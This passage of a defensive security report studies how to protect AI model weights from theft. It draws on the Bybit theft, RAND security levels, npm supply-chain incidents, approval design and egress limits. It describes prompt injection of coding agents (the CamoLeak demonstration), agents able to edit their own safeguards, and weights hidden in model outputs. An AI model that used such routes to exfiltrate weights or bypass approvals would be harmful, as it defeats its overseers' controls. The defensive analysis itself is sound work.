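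In August 2026, Bybit (2026) reported that it had recovered about $48.4 million and that more than 28 exchanges and custodians had frozen another $30.5 million. Together these are about 5% of the loss. Bybit does not say whether the first figure includes the roughly $43 million in cmETH that the token's team recovered soon after the theft. If it does, later efforts recovered only about $5 million.

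Bybit's lawsuit, in the federal court in Washington, names North Korea, its Reconnaissance General Bureau and the Lazarus Group. North Korea is unlikely to pay damages, so the preliminary injunction is probably more useful. It bars the unidentified holders of certain stolen coins from moving them while the case continues. German authorities also shut down the exchange eXch and later, with Swiss authorities, disrupted the mixer Cryptomixer.io, both of which had handled the stolen money. These actions make it harder to launder the proceeds of future thefts, but they recover little of what Bybit lost.

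Even this small recovery relied on a public ledger and on companies that could freeze coins, and neither exists for stolen weights. The thief could keep the weights on a private disk, and returning one copy would not show that no others remained. Laundering also costs coin thieves money, and the Wilson Center expects far less than $1.5 billion to reach the North Korean government, whereas a copied model is identical to the original. RAND says that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly by 2024, and cites press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

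A court could order a company to stop selling a stolen model, but it could do little about a government that ran one privately. The theft would matter less commercially as newer models appeared, but a model that could help someone build a weapon could still do so after better models existed.

The losses also fall on different people. Bybit lost money that backed its customers' deposits, so it had a strong reason to protect that money. An AI developer whose weights are stolen still has its model and may keep most of its customers, but the thief can run a copy without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND put the cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), compared with a reported $78 million to train GPT-4. Much of the harm could therefore fall on outsiders, and a developer that spends on security only in proportion to its own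 expected loss will probably spend too little.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to stealing weights, in nine categories. They include exploiting unpatched software, bribery and armed break-ins. An attacker usually combines several. The Bybit operation used at least three: the misuse of an employee's credentials, the compromise of a service that the victim relied on, and probably social engineering. RAND warns that strong protection against one category does not make up for a gap in another.

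The experts then rated how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker, which RAND calls operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). RAND defines each class by the resources available for a single operation and matches it with a security level meant to withstand it. RAND's follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), reprints the definitions. The last column gives an example of what each level requires.

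| Attacker | Resources for one operation | Security level and example |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: multi-factor login |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: weights stored only on servers, never on laptops |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access | SL3: use of the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
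| OC4: standard operations by leading state groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, help from a state | SL4: hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with knowledge years ahead of the public, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5: storage on a completely isolated network |

The levels summarise expert opinion, and nobody has tested them against real attackers of each class. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

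### Where the Bybit operation falls

On the public evidence, the operation fits OC3. RAND's definitions take precedence over its labels, so North Korean sponsorship alone does not put it in OC4. The attackers used a malicious project, stolen session tokens, an altered script and two small contracts, and carried out the theft 17 days after infecting the laptop. None of the accounts above mentions a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Ten experienced people could have done this work in a few months. The attackers made mistakes that a stronger team might have avoided, such as leaving the Kali label on their requests to AWS.

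There are good reasons for a higher rating. The attackers were patient, skilled with cloud systems and knowledgeable about Ethereum contracts. They used servers and fake projects from a wider campaign. Converting about $1 billion to bitcoin in eleven days took an organisation, although RAND's scale covers the theft and not the sale of the stolen assets. RAND's examples of OC4 include the operations of many leading state-sponsored groups, and RAND cites a claim that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations.

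The absence of a zero-day is weaker evidence for a low rating than it seems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give market prices for zero-days from $10,000 to $2.5 million, so an OC3 team could afford some. A stronger team would have no reason to use one if a stock-market project was enough to get in. Much of what the attackers did inside Safe's account is still unknown. The rating is therefore a minimum estimate of this group's ability, and a developer that expects to face the group should prepare for a more capable attacker.

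The security levels also don't fully match this attack path. SL3 is meant to stop an OC3 operation, and its regular comparison of systems with an approved baseline could have caught an altered file like Safe's. But RAND doesn't call for strict limits on which programs may run until SL4. Those limits address the step by which the attackers got in, so a developer worried about this kind of intrusion should adopt them early, whatever level it is aiming for.

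One financial theft does not show that TraderTraitor intends to steal weights. Every theft attributed to it in the previous section was of cryptocurrency, which it can turn into money through laundering networks it already uses. To profit from weights, it would need a buyer or enough computers to run the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a thief without such resources could sell stolen AI research to someone better equipped, and the same might be true of weights. The stronger reason for AI developers to study the Bybit theft is that other groups could use the same route to steal weights.

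### What a compromised workstation could reach

If an AI developer met SL2, its employees' laptops would hold no weights. An intruder could still use a laptop's credentials to reach the servers, as the attackers did at Safe, so the danger depends on what each employee's credentials allow.

The most direct danger is standing access, which is permission to read the weights at any time without a new request. An intruder who controls the session of an employee with standing access could get the files as the employee would. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have such access. Some said weights could not be secure unless the number fell to perhaps the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND proposes letting people use the weights through software that runs the model without handing over the files. This seems better, because most researchers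 need a model's answers more often than its files. But the developer has to build and maintain that software, and research on the model's internal workings will be slower.

An engineer with deployment rights may have no permission to read the weights but can change the software that runs the model, which must read them. An intruder with that engineer's access could add a few lines that copy the weights from the machines where they are loaded. This attack is the closest parallel to the altered page at Safe. RAND recommends that any code touching the weights be short and simple and use as little outside code as possible. Engineers would have to give up some convenient libraries, and new features would take longer to add.

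Research knowledge is the third thing an attacker could reach. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Developers can keep weights on a few servers, but insights are scattered across code, notes, messages and people's memories, so malicious code on a researcher's workstation could expose them without any further step into the cloud. Some insights are only a few lines long, so a limit on outgoing data that would delay the theft of weights would not stop their theft.

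Stolen insights about how to train models can be worth more than a stolen model, because they improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms have recently had roughly the same effect as tripling the available computing power each year. But the thief needs computers, data and engineers to use these insights, so a well-equipped rival would gain much more than a small criminal group.

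Their main remedy is to give each team access only to the knowledge it needs. This is an informal habit at the second of their five levels, and the company's login system enforces it from the third level up. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that strong measures were necessary and costly, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth the cost to a particular company. Strict separation burdens AI research because people often need to combine ideas from several teams. It is easier to justify for the few methods that would most help a rival than for all of a company's code.

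### Two package attacks that reached OpenAI

On 31 March 2026, attackers reached an OpenAI system through Axios, a widely used JavaScript library. They had taken over its maintainer's npm account and published two versions that installed a backdoor, according to The Hacker News (2026). OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that an automated process for signing the company's Mac applications downloaded and ran one of the two versions. The process had access to a certificate that identifies software as OpenAI's.

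OpenAI concluded from the order and timing of the steps that the attackers probably did not get the certificate, but replaced it anyway. It found no evidence that they had reached user data or its intellectual property. It blamed its own configuration, which referred to an outside component by a label that can be moved to a new version, and accepted packages no matter how recently they had been published.

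With the certificate, the attackers could have made malware look like an OpenAI application, but nothing suggests that they came near any weights. Although this was not a workstation compromise, it shows that an outside tool can reach a sensitive system without any employee accepting a stranger's file. Google attributes the Axios attack to UNC1069, a North Korean group that it tracks separately from TraderTraitor. Axios has so many users that the attackers may not have been targeting OpenAI in particular.

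A second attack, in May, more closely resembled the one at Safe. Malware from TanStack, another set of public packages, infected two employees' devices, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). The malware accessed some of the internal code repositories those employees could use and stole a limited number of credentials. The repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's applications. OpenAI hired an outside forensic firm and found no misuse of the credentials or compromise of its production systems or intellectual property.

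That result is reassuring, though it rests on OpenAI's own account. The malware was built to collect credentials, and it had entered repositories of internal source code. A person with the same access and an interest in AI research might have copied the code instead. OpenAI did not describe what separated the two devices from its weights, so the incident provides evidence about how exposed the code and credentials were, but little about the weights.

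OpenAI had started to install new protections after the Axios attack, but these two devices had not yet received them. One of these protections was a minimum package age, which makes a computer refuse any version published too recently. Mistral (2026), a French AI company, reported that malware from the same campaign had affected a developer's device and led to poisoned versions of the software kits that Mistral's customers use. The poisoned versions stayed online for about three hours, so a customer who waited a day before installing new versions would have avoided them. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so someone must be able to approve exceptions.

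### Coding agents with a developer's credentials

A coding agent is an AI program that reads and edits files, installs packages and runs commands for a developer. If it runs under the developer's account, anyone who can influence it may gain the developer's access. The attackers who compromised Safe needed a person to run their project. With an agent, asking for a summary of the project may be enough, because the agent can follow instructions hidden in a file, an attack called prompt injection.

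Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe CamoLeak, a flaw in the assistant GitHub Copilot Chat. In a 2025 demonstration, researchers used the flaw and prompt injection to extract source code and AWS keys from private repositories.

The evidence from TraderTraitor's own operations is less clear. In the 2025 theft from an unnamed cryptocurrency firm, the victim opened the trojanised archive in a programming environment with AI assistance, according to Google's account in The Hacker News (2026). The malicious code then started a program disguised as a standard tool for managing containers. It is unclear from the account whether the developer or the AI assistant ran the code, so it does not show that the assistant made the theft easier. Google has also described a different group, UNC6780, whose malware hides files in the project folders that coding assistants use, according to Infosecurity Magazine's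 *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. Developers expect clutter in those folders and are less likely to notice an extra file.

Agents also make intrusions harder to spot. Safe's attackers kept to the developer's working hours, but an intruder has less need to do so if an agent legitimately runs hundreds of commands overnight. An alarm for unusual activity will then either miss more intrusions or go off too often. An agent may also have wider access than the person using it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an assistant connected to all of a company's code could reveal one team's secrets in its suggestions to another team.

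The most useful precaution is to give each agent its own identity, with short-lived credentials for a single project, and to run it on a machine that holds none of the developer's saved logins. The agent should have no permission to read weights or change the software that serves them. An agent that follows a hidden instruction could then do only what that project's credentials allow. These limits make the agent less capable, since it cannot repair a production system it cannot reach, and developers will ask for exceptions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would also ban, at their fourth level, coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems. The ban keeps code away from an outside provider, but an assistant on the company's own machines can still follow an instruction hidden in a file, so its credentials need the same limits.

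## Requiring several people to approve operations on model weights

An intruder who controls one engineer's session, or a coding agent that runs under it, can do anything that engineer can do alone. Multi-party approval requires two or more people to consent to a sensitive operation, so no one person can carry out the most dangerous operations. It also helps against bribed employees and honest mistakes. Bybit had such a rule, but it failed because the signers all read the same altered page and then signed a different transaction from the one it showed. An AI developer that adopts the rule therefore has to decide what its approvers will see and exactly what their approval will cover, as well as how many approvers to require.

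### What the published benchmarks ask for

RAND's approval rules apply to what it calls "sensitive interactions", which include accessing the weights directly, working on code that can read them, and working on code or settings that affect the system's security. At SL2, an employee must confirm such an interaction with a hardware security key unless they have done so within the last minute or so. This shows that someone with the key is present, but it involves only one person.

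Starting at SL3, several people must approve each full copy of the weights that staff make, for example to set up a new data centre. The approvers must include a senior executive, such as the head of information security. Each approval covers a fixed number of copies, and no more than 20 people may have the ability to make them. At least two people must approve any update to sensitive code. RAND also says that nobody should be able to bypass this approval by forcing a change through, editing the files directly or exploiting a flaw in the tool.

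SL4 adds a wait of at least 24 hours before a proposed change to the code that handles the weights can take effect. An attacker who controlled several employees' devices could otherwise propose a malicious change and approve it overnight. Attackers had that level of control at both Radiant and Binance.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns RAND's highest security level, SL5, into specific requirements. It is a preliminary draft, written for a non-profit task force that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and it adapts a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The draft requires two people to authorise critical operations on the weights or on the encryption keys that guard them. For operations on the weights, at least one must be a "custodian", a member of the most heavily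 vetted group of staff. Thiergart and colleagues explain that a second person is needed because private companies have limited means of vetting their employees against a sophisticated adversary. NIST also suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder.

Both documents are more precise about who must consent than about what those people see. Thiergart and colleagues guard against common-mode failure elsewhere by requiring two network encryptors from different suppliers on each link between sites, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. They do not apply the same reasoning to the screens on which custodians read requests, which is where Bybit's signers failed. The omission may be deliberate, because their first draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, and a company could build a second display in months.

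A separate RAND list of controls for model weights includes role-based access, hashes and digital signatures, but no rule that several people must approve anything. A company that implemented only those controls could still leave one administrator able to copy all the weights.

### What AI developers have disclosed

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which were stricter than its earlier safeguards. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorization for access to weights and a rule that employees' devices may run only approved programs. Its report on the safeguards also lists change management and limits on outgoing data, and Anthropic said it might revise the measures as it learned more. It aimed the controls mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. The Bybit attackers worked for a state, although their visible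 methods were within the means of a well-funded criminal group.

This is a company's account of its own practice. To judge whether the control works, an outsider would need to know what the two parties see, how often they refuse a request, and what happened when someone tried to deceive them.

Outside scoring of published policies does not fill that gap, because it assesses what a company wrote, and a company with a better document might still run its approvals badly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% for measurable containment thresholds. The developer had promised controls, based on RAND's recommendations, that would make theft "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors". The criticism is fair, since nobody could tell from that wording when the developer had kept its promise.

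OpenAI and Google have a looser link to these rules. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's head of information security, a former head of information security at Google DeepMind, and several Anthropic staff. They add that the people they thank do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft, and the acknowledgment is not evidence of how any of these companies approves a copy of its weights. Even a company's adoption of the draft would not show this, because the draft lets the company's own security chief certify its secure facilities. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

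### Choosing the operations

Designing an approval system starts with listing the operations that need approval. These include copying the weights, changing the code allowed to read them, granting someone access, and making any change to the approval system itself. Otherwise, an intruder who can add an account to the list of approvers, or lower the required number from three to one, could get an operation approved without deceiving anyone.

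Requiring approval for more operations causes approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop reading them. If two people must each spend five minutes on a careful check, two requests a day take 20 minutes of staff time, while a hundred take almost 17 hours. Approvers with other work will start to approve requests without checking them. If fatigue raises each approver's chance of missing a bad request from one in ten to one in two, three independent approvers let through one bad request in eight instead of one in a thousand.

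RAND's rule on copies is a partial solution because one approval can cover a set number of copies. A company that needs 40 for a new data centre can ask once, and software can count them. Software can also reject any request that breaks a fixed rule before a person sees it. But an approval that covers many copies is more valuable to a thief, who needs to divert only one of them.

But making requests rare isn't enough to make people check them carefully. Bybit's executives approved a transfer from the cold wallet only every two or three weeks, and Ben Zhou still signed without fully checking. RAND and Thiergart and colleagues don't say how many requests a person can handle before the checks become a formality, so a developer would have to test its own approvers to find out.

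Another objection is that requiring approvals causes delay, especially for changes to code. Thiergart and colleagues confine the weights to "Weight Enclaves", isolated groups of machines that run only tested and signed code and don't allow interactive programming. A researcher who studies a model's internal workings may revise a program many times in a day. If each revision required a 24-hour wait, 20 revisions would mean four working weeks of waiting. RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research, would break its rules because they give full access to the weights. The experts it interviewed disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that were likely to slow people down.

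Most research can avoid the wait. Thiergart and colleagues let code that has not passed full human review run in confined environments outside the enclaves, including experiments that AI models write and run themselves. RAND would give researchers reviewed interfaces that support fine-tuning without giving them the weight files. Only the minority who must read the weights directly would then have to wait. Some of them could develop their programs on a small, unprotected model first, but a method that works there may fail on the large one, and they would have to wait again.

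NIST warns that two-person control carries a risk when public safety requires an immediate response. For an AI developer, most urgent actions reduce access, such as shutting down a server, cancelling a credential or blocking a connection. One person should be able to do any of these alone, and should need a second approval only to restore or widen access.

### What approvers see, and whether they can judge it

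Before approving a request to copy model weights, an approver needs to see which version will be copied, where it will go, how many copies the request allows, which software will do the copying, and who asked for it and why. The approver should check these details against a source other than the requester's screen, such as the company's deployment plan. At least one approver should read the request on a separate device with its own display software, so that an attacker cannot deceive every approver by altering one page.

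An accurate display helps only if the approver can judge what it shows. The executive whose consent RAND requires probably knows whether the company is opening a new data centre, but may be unable to read a change to the code. The company can therefore ask the executive to confirm the purpose and destination, and an engineer from another team to confirm that the code matches its description and does nothing else.

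It can be very hard for an engineer to judge whether code could leak the weights. RAND gives the example of code that returns a single weight chosen by its position in the file. It looks harmless, but anyone who runs it enough times can get the whole model. Thiergart and colleagues describe the general problem as a "composition attack", in which someone extracts data by combining operations that are each authorised. An approver who considers requests one at a time may approve every step of such an attack.

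One defense against composition attacks is to allow so few kinds of operation that experts can examine the combinations in advance. Another is to have the hardware accept operations only in an approved order. Thiergart and colleagues suggest both, but report that current implementations cannot prevent these attacks. They list whether these methods are feasible for training, serving and research as an open question. Until someone answers it, approval of code depends on reviewers being able to imagine how a thief would misuse it.

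### Binding the approval to the operation

In many approval systems, a click records only that someone approved, say, request 512. If the contents of that request change afterwards, the approval still applies. To prevent this, the system should put the request's details in a fixed record and hash it, and each approver's hardware key should sign the hash.

| Field in the record | What it prevents |
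|---|---|
| Hash of the weights file | Substituting another model |
| Identity key of the receiving machines | Redirecting the copy |
| Hash of the copying software | Running altered code with a valid approval |
| Number of copies | Making extra copies |
| One-time number and expiry time | Reusing an old approval |

Hashing a large model doesn't take long enough to be an obstacle. At one gigabyte per second, a terabyte takes about 17 minutes, and the developer has to hash each saved version only once.

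The system that releases the weights must itself recompute the hash from the operation it is about to perform, and refuse unless enough valid signatures match that hash. It should not rely on a database record marked "approved", because an intruder who can write to the database can forge that record.

Thiergart and colleagues would enforce dual authorization either through an approval workflow or by splitting secret knowledge between people. A simple way to split the key *K* that decrypts the weights is to generate a random number *A* of the same length. One custodian holds *A*, and the other holds *B* = *K* ⊕ *A*, where ⊕ compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Each share alone is indistinguishable from random bits, but combining them recovers the key, since *K* = *A* ⊕ *B*.

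Splitting the key guarantees that two people take part, but it doesn't restrict where they can send the weights. Whoever holds the reassembled key can use it for any purpose. The shares should therefore be combined only inside the release system, after it has checked the signed record.

### Protecting the approval tool

The people who maintain the approval tool could alter it to show one request and submit another. Another NIST control, *CM-5(4)*, addresses this. As reproduced in Cloudaware's *CM-5(4) Access Restrictions for Change*, it requires dual authorization for changes to system components that the organisation chooses. An AI developer should include the approval page, the list of approvers, the release system and the software that builds all of them. Adnan Khan's criticism of Safe's release process shows why the build software should be included.

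Maintainers would normally use the approval tool to approve changes to the tool itself, so an intruder who has already altered it can make a malicious change look harmless. Reviewers should therefore read these changes on a separate system, and at least one reviewer should come from outside the maintenance team. The release system should accept approvals only from a known version of the tool, and someone should regularly compare the running version with the approved one. These checks slow repairs to the tool, and while it is broken nobody can approve a legitimate copy of the weights. That is usually tolerable, because a model already in service does not need a new copy to keep running.

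Coding agents are a new kind of maintainer. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes an AI lab that requires several people to approve access to its most sensitive assets, but whose security design does not account for sophisticated insiders or nation-state attackers. The lab's internal coding agents can read the code of their own safeguards and could technically try to change it. An agent should have no permission to submit changes to the approval tool, and its approval should never count as one of those required.

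Agents can also weaken human review. If both reviewers ask the same AI model to summarise a change, they share a source of error, much as Bybit's signers did. Thiergart and colleagues warn of code written to deceive AI reviewers. One of the two people should read the change without AI help, which is practical only if the tool is small.

### A checkpoint copied to the wrong cluster

Suppose an AI company has finished training a model and wants to copy a checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) to its serving cluster, the machines that run the model for customers. An engineer files the request, and three approvers see "serving cluster" on their screens, but the request actually names a test cluster. The company owns the test cluster too, but many more employees can log in to it, and an intruder has already logged in.

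The destination could have changed at any of three points. An altered page could have shown the approvers the right cluster while sending a different one to their keys for signing, as happened to Bybit. Someone could have edited the request after the approvers signed the correct version. The request could also have named the serving cluster correctly while an altered address book sent the data to the test cluster. The table covers each control on its own.

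| Control | Changed before signing | Changed after signing | Address redirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| More approvers using the same page | Lets it pass | Lets it pass | Lets it pass |
| Approvers read the request on a separate device | Stops it, if they read carefully | Lets it pass | Lets it pass |
| Release system compares the request with the signed hash | Lets it pass | Stops it | Lets it pass |
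| Release rule: this checkpoint may go only to the serving cluster | Stops it | Stops it | Lets it pass |
| Receiving machines prove their identity with a hardware key | Lets it pass | Lets it pass | Stops it |

The signed hash does not help in the first case because the approvers did sign for the test cluster. Bybit's wallet made an equivalent check, and the signatures were valid. A signed hash protects an approval only after it is given, so approvers still need a reliable way to see what they are signing.

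The last two controls together stop all three versions without relying on anyone's attention. The release rule resembles the guard that would have blocked Bybit's transaction. The identity check needs suitable hardware. Thiergart and colleagues already require AI chips that can prove their identity, and that they run authorised firmware, before they receive sensitive data. This requirement is meant to defend against a compromised host computer, but it would also expose a false address, provided the release system knows which chips belong to the serving cluster.

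Approvers are still needed with these two controls in place. A request to send a second, unneeded copy to the genuine serving cluster would satisfy both controls, and only a person who knew the deployment plan would object. The rule also has to change whenever the company opens a new cluster. An intruder will then try to get the test cluster onto the list, so the company should treat changing the rule as seriously as copying the weights.

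### Testing with a harmless substitution

A test team can rehearse the attack without touching a real model:

1. Fill a file with random numbers, give it the size and format of a checkpoint, and register it as one.
2. Set up two empty clusters that the team controls, and allow the file to go to only one of them.
3. File an ordinary request, and change the destination at one of the three points.
4. Record who or what noticed, how long it took, and whether any data arrived at the wrong cluster.
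5. Repeat for the other two points, and send some honest requests to find out how often the system refuses those.

A few executives should know the test dates. The approvers should know that tests take place but not when, and nobody should be punished for failing one, or people will hide their mistakes. At SL3, RAND recommends that an outside team run these tests, with employee credentials and access to the system's design and code. It also recommends testing each independent layer of security separately and treating the failure of any one as a failure of the whole. The team should therefore switch off the release rule in a test copy of the system and see whether the approvers catch the substitution.

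Approvers need more testing than software does. A release system that rejects a false destination will keep rejecting it until somebody changes the system, so one test after each update is usually enough. An approver may catch one substitution and miss the next. Even if approvers catch all of 20 independent substitutions, their true failure rate could be almost 14%, because people who fail that often have about a 5% chance of a perfect score (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). More tests would narrow the range, but each one takes approvers' time and adds to the fatigue the tests are meant to measure. But seeing a false request every month also gives approvers a reason to keep reading the requests.

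### Access that needs no approval

The example assumes that every copy passes through the release system, but many people and programs may be able to read the weights without submitting a request. One route is the serving software, which an engineer with deployment rights can change. Another is through backups, which the separate RAND list advises developers to make regularly, because each backup is one more copy that somebody might read.

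At SL3, RAND recommends ending people's standing access to model weights, so that permissions expire and need renewal. No outside service may reach the weights, and at most 50 people may work with them directly, only on an isolated network. To apply these limits, a developer would first have to find every copy of the weights it already has, including copies researchers made for convenience.

Requiring approval is harder for a service that answers customers, because it must read the model's weights continuously. The company can require two approvals for every change to the serving code and have the chips reject unsigned code, as Thiergart and colleagues propose. Attackers would then target the signing process, the kind of system that the malicious Axios package reached at OpenAI.

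Hardware could narrow the route further. RAND recommends confidential computing at SL4, in which a protected part of the processor holds the decryption key, runs only audited and signed code, and releases only the model's answers. Thiergart and colleagues find that commercial chips still fall short. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for instance, depend on the main processor to isolate their memory, and commercial chips are not designed to resist physical attack. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes dedicated hardware that would keep custody of the weights where confidential computing is not secure enough. RAND proposed a similar device in 2024 and knew of no working example.

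Such a device would have to release the model's answers continuously. No one could approve each answer, and an intruder who controlled the code inside the device could try to hide pieces of the weights in the answers.

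## Keeping model weights behind an air gap or a bandwidth limit

Approval rules cannot cover every answer a model sends out, so an AI developer can also limit what can physically leave the place that holds the weights. An air gap removes every network connection to the outside. An egress limit keeps a connection but caps how much data can leave in a given time, so even an intruder with full control inside would need months or years to copy the weights out.

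### Air gaps and the Bybit theft

Bybit's signing keys stayed on offline devices, and no investigator reported that anyone had extracted one, so the theft is not evidence that isolation fails to prevent copying. The attackers altered a supplier's web page instead, which suggests they thought the keys were harder to reach.

The signers' online computers passed the harmful transaction to the hardware wallets that held the keys, just as they had passed on Bybit's own transfers. The protection a gap provides therefore depends on what its owner allows across it and how the owner checks it.

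Stealing model weights requires moving far more data out than the Bybit theft did. An Ethereum signature is 65 bytes long, so the attackers needed fewer than 200 bytes from Bybit's three signing devices, and no workable cap on outgoing data would have stopped them. A thief who gets malicious code into a weight store must still extract the weights, which may take up terabytes. An AI developer can therefore prevent copying with a tight enough limit on outgoing data, even if its checks on incoming material are imperfect.

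Limiting how much data can leave a network does not prevent sabotage, because a saboteur doesn't need to take anything out. The best-known example is Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at an isolated Iranian nuclear plant. RAND cites press reports that the malware got in through hacked suppliers and that a Dutch mole helped. Someone who altered an AI developer's training code or data could ruin a model, or train a hidden behaviour into it, without copying any weights.

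### What has to cross the gap

Thiergart and colleagues propose putting an AI company's most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Weight Enclaves inside that network would hold the weights. Staff elsewhere on the network could send code and requests to an enclave but could not read the weights.

Even this design has a lot of traffic in and out. The checks in the table come from Thiergart and colleagues, except the one on user requests, which RAND recommends at SL4. Firmware is the built-in software that controls a device.

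| What crosses | Check | How a compromised supplier or developer could still matter |
|---|---|---|
| Software and firmware updates | AI chips accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer; the company tests and signs other software | An intruder at the manufacturer could get malicious firmware signed |
| Training code | The company tests and signs it, and the enclave runs nothing else | An intruder on a developer's laptop could add lines that reviewers miss |
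| Training data | A separate staging area holds it until it passes screening | A supplier could deliver poisoned examples that the screening misses |
| User requests | Simple hardware passes on requests for answers and little else | A request could activate code that someone planted earlier |
| Model outputs | Hardware caps the total outflow, and staff monitor it | Planted code could hide pieces of the weights in answers |
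| Maintenance staff | A fully vetted employee escorts each visitor and logs the work | A technician could install a tampered part that looks normal |

An enclave that runs only signed code would have blocked the attackers' method at Safe, where they wrote their script directly into live storage. They would have had to get their change through testing and signing, which is harder, but an intruder who controls a developer's laptop or the build system can try it.

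Hardware is harder to check than code. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who modifies a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. They recommend that the company test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery, for instance to confirm that the chips reject unsigned firmware. Such a test can expose a missing feature, but it would probably not find a backdoor that stays inactive until someone triggers it. They also recommend physical inspection and using several suppliers where the market allows, although few companies make leading AI chips.

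Data screening is the weakest check. In a staging area physically separate from the internal systems, software examines all text, images, sound and code that a model might take in. People then review what the software flags, or a sample if there is too much. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available methods are not good enough against a sophisticated attacker. They therefore propose recording which version of the software screened each item, so that staff can rescreen old data when the software improves. The delay will be a problem for a developer that needs fresh data every day.

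Only the most heavily vetted staff may enter the most sensitive rooms, so visitors need an escort. Staff always enter in pairs, through double doors that stop one person from following another in. RAND goes further and says that staff at SL5 should never connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to repair a critical failure, although this rule would make outages last longer.

The rooms follow US government standards for handling secret intelligence. They have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, normally no windows, and no wireless equipment. Thiergart and colleagues want shielded racks for the machines that process the weights, because a state can recover information from the radio signals that electronics give off. The racks would weaken those signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The draft does not yet settle whether an enclave needs its own rack, room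 or building.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

An egress limit caps how much data an attacker can steal over the network, even by a method the defender has not imagined. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the example of a data centre that lets out only 10 GB, so no network attack can steal more than that.

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and stores each in one byte. The file is then 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 trillion bits. Dividing its size in bits by the connection speed in bits per second gives the transfer time in seconds. The table also includes two smaller versions that a thief might accept.

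| What the thief copies | 10 Gbit/s | 100 Mbit/s | 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full file, 1 TB | 13 minutes | 22 hours | 93 days |
| Half a byte per parameter, 500 GB | 7 minutes | 11 hours | 46 days |
| One-tenth of the full size, 100 GB | 80 seconds | 2 hours | 9 days |

Sixteen days passed between the attackers' entry into Safe's cloud account and the theft from Bybit. An intruder limited to 1 Mbit/s could move 173 GB in that time, about 17% of the full file. This is an upper limit for an uncompressed file, because it assumes that the intruder finds the weights on the first day, has the whole connection to themselves and sends data without a break while nobody notices.

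Compression shortens the time needed to steal weights through a bandwidth limit. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief will keep only half a byte per parameter, because models stored that way still perform decently. Many models also consist of separate "experts", only some of which work on a given request, and a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore recommends treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are. On that assumption, a thief could take everything useful in less than sixteen days at 1 Mbit/s. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) also warns that compression makes theft easier, and studies ways to make weights harder to compress.

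The bandwidth cap has to apply to the total across all connections, because ten connections of 1 Mbit/s each would let the full file out in nine days. If a company keeps copies at ten sites with separate caps, a thief who has broken into all of them can take a different tenth from each. Someone could also carry a terabyte out on a disk, which is why RAND bans digital devices near the weights at SL4. At SL5 it allows only storage that can hold at most one-hundredth of the weights, and suggests optical discs.

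### Choosing the limit

RAND proposes a different cap on outgoing data at each of its higher security levels. At SL3, researchers who run their own code on the weights must together take out less than 1% of the weights' size per year. At SL4, the limit is about 5% per year across all network connections, and hardware enforces it, for example through cables that cannot carry more. At SL5, no more than 50 GB per month may leave the isolated network by any means.

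For a 1 TB model, the SL4 cap allows 50 GB a year, while the SL5 ceiling allows 600 GB. The two are equal only for a 12 TB model. The SL5 rule is still stricter in practice because several people must review whatever leaves. RAND's SL3 examples also exceed its own rule. A quota of 1 GB a month for each researcher, with up to 50 accounts, allows up to 600 GB a year instead of 10 GB. A developer should calculate the cap from the size of its own model and its number of accounts.

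Thiergart and colleagues give no fixed number for the limit, which they say should depend on the model's size and the expected attacker. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) suggests that copying should be possible, so that the company can make backups, but slow enough for staff to detect and stop a theft. RAND's SL4 cap does well by that test. An intruder could take only 2.2 GB in sixteen days, about 2% of even the 100 GB version. Copying all of that version would take about two years, but the cap is useful only if staff are watching for a theft. RAND recommends placing software alongside the weights to keep trying to send data to the internet, so that staff learn of any gap in the isolation.

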